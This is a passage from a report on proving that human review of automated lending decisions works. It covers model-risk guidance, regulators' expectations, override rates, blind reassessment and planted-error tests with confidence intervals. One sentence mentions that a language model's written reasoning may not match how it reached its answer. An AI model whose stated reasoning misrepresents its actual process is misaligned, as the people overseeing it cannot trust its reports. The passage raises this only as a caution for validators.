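Its definition of a model covers only part of a lending decision. A model applies statistical, economic or financial theory to data to produce a quantitative estimate. The definition excludes deterministic rules without such theory. The lender's credit score is clearly a model, but the rule that refuses anyone below 580 may not be, and the human review of the refusal is not. A bank could therefore validate the score thoroughly and never examine the threshold or the review. The bank should test all three together because the applicant experiences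 them as one decision.

The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents. The OCC's later framework for examiners partly fills this gap. The OCC (2026) announced that the three agencies would ask for public comments on how banks use such systems.

British firms have had a similar problem without such an exclusion. Several participants at the Bank of England's roundtables thought that traditional validation, which focuses on how a model turns inputs into outputs, would have to change as agents spread. They wanted more testing, more monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. One member of the Bank's industry group said that language models can at least leave a trail of reasoning that people can follow. But a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer, so a validator should use it to look for faults, not as proof that there are none.

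Independent challenge means that people who did not build a model, and do not gain from its success, try to find its weaknesses and can get them fixed. The 2011 guidance called this "effective challenge" and made it depend on incentives, competence and influence. The lender's sales director would have the wrong incentives if his bonus rose with the number of loans. A junior auditor might have no stake in the outcome but not know enough to question a credit model. An outside expert might know enough but lack the influence to delay a launch.

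A better arrangement would give the job to a validator who reports to the chief risk officer, and require any committee that overrules her to explain why in writing. The best record of her influence is a list of launches that she stopped, delayed or changed. If she has approved all 40 models she reviewed, nobody can tell from her signatures whether the models were excellent or her challenge was weak. Competence may be the scarcest of the three qualities. Firms told the Bank of England that shortages of AI skills could be one reason their risk departments are so cautious about the technology.

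The same person could challenge the human review by asking whether the reviewers' screen shows the information they need to spot an error, and then measuring how many errors they spot.

### What SEC examiners and the Financial Stability Board want

SEC examiners begin with a firm's documents. In late 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the agency had asked investment advisers for records on their AI-related marketing, the algorithms managing client portfolios, their outside suppliers and their compliance training. In its examination priorities for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the SEC told firms that examiners would check whether their claims about AI were accurate and whether they had adequate policies and procedures to monitor or supervise its use in areas such as fraud detection, money-laundering controls and trading.

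Many firms would struggle to prove that their supervision was adequate. Few have adopted clear policies on human oversight or on how suppliers should handle cybersecurity, according to *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026).

A broker that advertises "an expert reviews every AI recommendation" has made a factual claim to investors, and it is harder to prove than a more modest one. An examiner can compare the claim with the review logs. If experts opened only 30% of the recommendations, the broker has a problem with its advertising even if all the recommendations were sound.

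The Financial Stability Board (FSB) also issued guidance in 2026. *Full recourse* (Panda and Basu, 2026) starts from that guidance in advising bank executives on using AI agents, and argues that accountability stays with the bank. The FSB cannot penalise banks, so its guidance affects firms mainly through what national regulators adopt. But its officials prefer controls over the whole process, and a signature at the end of an agent's work proves little about the earlier steps, so a bank would need test results from each one.

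### The lender's evidence file

If a regulator asked the lender to prove that its review of September's 6,000 refusals was adequate, the lender would start with evidence that its reviewers had the authority to reverse them. A job description that grants this authority is weak evidence. Better evidence is the software's settings, which show that a reviewer can reverse a refusal as easily as confirm it, and a list of any reversals that managers later undid. If managers undid half of them, the reviewers had little real authority.

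The training record should show what each reviewer learned, not just that she attended. A useful course would cover the kinds of applicant the model tends to misjudge and end with sample files for her to assess. The lender should keep the results and repeat the course after a major update to the model, because the new version may make different mistakes.

The lender should keep the full distribution of time spent per file, because very different reviews can produce the same average. An average of 4.8 minutes could mean that the reviewers spent 4.8 minutes on every file, or that they spent half an hour on each of the 600 most doubtful files and two minutes on each of the other 5,400. Both add up to 480 hours. The average also hides files that someone confirmed in four seconds. The lender should also log which documents the reviewer opened. It should not turn these figures into targets, because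 a reviewer who is required to spend at least four minutes on a file can leave it open without reading it.

The next item in the file is the override rate, with the reasons for the overrides. In September the reviewers reversed 291 refusals, or 4.9%. If they gave "debt belongs to someone else" as the reason for 90 of these, the lender has found a fault in how it matches people to debts. Correcting it would also help applicants whose reviewers missed the fault. The file should show that somebody read the reasons and made the correction. Under the 2011 American guidance, banks were supposed to analyse overrides this way, and to treat a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model might need rebuilding.

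These records should all identify the model version in use at the time, because a test from March is weak evidence about a model that the lender installed in June. The lender also has to decide how long to keep them. Keeping logs for six months would satisfy the AI Act's minimum, but Uber's fine in 2026 concerned events that went back to 2018. Data protection law discourages firms from keeping applicants' files indefinitely. The lender can delete the personal details when it no longer needs them and keep the statistics, test results and minutes for longer.

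### Why an override rate near zero is ambiguous

If the reviewers had reversed only six of the 6,000 refusals, the override rate would be 0.1%. The model might have made six mistakes and the reviewers found them all, or it might have made 300 and they found 2% of them. The log would look the same in both cases. The rate might also be low because reversing a refusal requires a manager's signature, or because another team removes the doubtful cases first.

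A high override rate is no safer than a low one as evidence of adequate supervision. Earnest's underwriters overrode their model freely, and the Massachusetts attorney general treated that freedom as part of the problem.

To interpret the rate, the lender has to check refusals that its reviewers confirmed. It could give a random sample of the files to experienced underwriters who see neither the score nor the first decision. The sample must be large enough, because if the underwriters reassess 50 confirmed refusals and find nothing wrong, up to about 6% of all confirmed refusals could still be wrong (statisticians divide three by the sample size to get this limit). Six per cent of 6,000 is 360, so the lender could get this result even if its model wrongly refused 300 people a month and its reviewers caught almost none of the errors.

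### A test with planted errors

A planted-error test measures detection directly, because the lender knows where the errors are. To make a test file, the lender can take an old loan that the borrower repaid, change the identifying details, and add a stranger's debt large enough that the system refuses the application. A reviewer who confirms that refusal has missed a known error. Adding 50 such files to September's queue would take about four of the reviewers' 480 hours. The lender must make sure that no real person receives a letter as a result.

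Suppose the reviewers catch 20 of the 50, or 40%. With so few files, luck affects the result, so the lender should report a range. For a detection rate *p* in a sample of *n* files, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives the 95% range as:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

With *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 50, this becomes (0.438 ± 0.141) ÷ 1.077, or about 28% to 54%. If the model wrongly refuses 300 people a month and real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the reviewers probably catch between 83 and 161 of those wrongful refusals. The lender can say with some confidence that its reviewers miss a large share of the errors, but not that they catch at least 40%.

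More files narrow the range, but slowly. Catching 80 errors out of 200 would give a range of 33% to 47%, about half as wide for four times the work. The test is a poor way to compare individuals. A reviewer who caught five of her 12 planted errors would have a range of 19% to 68%, so she could be either the best or the worst on the team. Even if the whole team caught 28 out of 50 in the next test, the improvement could be due to chance.

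The kinds of error reviewers miss may be more informative than the total. For example, they might catch 18 of the 25 planted errors visible on their screen but two of the 25 that appear only in the credit agency's full report. In that case, more training would probably achieve little, and the lender should put the full report on the screen instead.

A detection rate is also easy to inflate. A reviewer who reversed every refusal would catch all 50 planted errors but also approve thousands of loans that borrowers could not repay. So the lender must also check the reversals, for example by having a senior underwriter reassess a random 60 of September's 291 without knowing what the reviewer decided. If more than half of the reversals are mistakes, the review adds more errors than it removes. Finding 35 mistakes among the 60 would suggest that this is happening but not quite settle it, because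 the error rate across all 291 could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 70%.

Stray debts test only one kind of failure. To find out whether reviewers notice when the model misjudges the self-employed, the lender could use the files of self-employed borrowers who were accepted by an earlier model and repaid, but whom the current model would refuse. This test is less certain, because someone with a 30% risk of default will usually repay, and refusing them might still have been reasonable, so the lender should report these results separately. Someone other than the reviewers' manager should choose the files and mark the answers, because a low score also reflects badly on the manager.

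### Which evidence proves most

The items in the file can be ranked by how close they come to showing that the review finds errors, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it can prove | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The lender intended people to review refusals | Whether they did |
| Authority and training | Reviewers were able to change an outcome | Whether they used that ability |
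| Time and documents opened | Reviewers had a chance to notice an error | Whether they noticed it |
| Overrides with reasons | Review changed some outcomes | Whether the changes were right, and what reviewers missed |
| Blind reassessment of a random sample | How many decisions a second expert would change | Whether the second expert is right |
| Planted errors, with checks on reversals | What share of known errors reviewers catch, and at what cost | Whether real errors are as easy to find |

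The weaker items of evidence are still necessary. A regulator applying the GDPR's test for meaningful involvement will ask about the reviewers' authority and competence, which a detection rate does not establish. A good test score is also weak evidence that supervision was adequate in a month when half the reviewers were on leave. But if the lender can afford only one more piece of evidence, it should choose a test over a longer policy.

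### When the file replaces the work

A serious objection is that firms will concentrate on documenting their supervision and neglect the supervision itself. The accounting scholar Michael Power observed in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control instead of its actual work, and that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. TSB's 972-page board memo and Knight Capital's annual certificate both fit his description.

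Writing records also takes time away from the review they document. If the lender makes its reviewers write a one-minute note on every refusal, the notes take 100 hours a month, more than a fifth of all the time available for review. Reviewers then have 3.8 minutes to examine each file instead of 4.8. A regulator who saw 6,000 written reasons might still conclude that the review had improved.

The objection is strongest against records that look the same whether or not supervision is working, such as a policy, an attendance list or a box marked "reviewed". Reviewers can fail a planted-error test, so it is less likely to become a formality. Managers could still weaken it by planting only obvious mistakes or telling reviewers which week to expect them, which is another reason to have an independent person run it.

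Firms also have a reason to avoid tests that might embarrass them, since a regulator could later read that the reviewers missed, for example, 60% of the errors. A lender that learns this and changes nothing has created evidence against itself. If it redesigns the review screen and tests again, it can show that it was actively supervising, which favourable paperwork cannot show.

The lender can reduce the burden by relying on records that the work produces anyway, such as timestamps and logs of the documents opened. It could require a note for every reversal but only a random tenth of confirmations. That would take about 14 hours a month instead of 100, freeing time for some 170 half-hour reviews. But confirming a refusal would then usually be quicker than reversing one, so the lender would have to watch whether its reviewers began to agree with the model more often, and use planted errors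 to test whether that agreement was justified.
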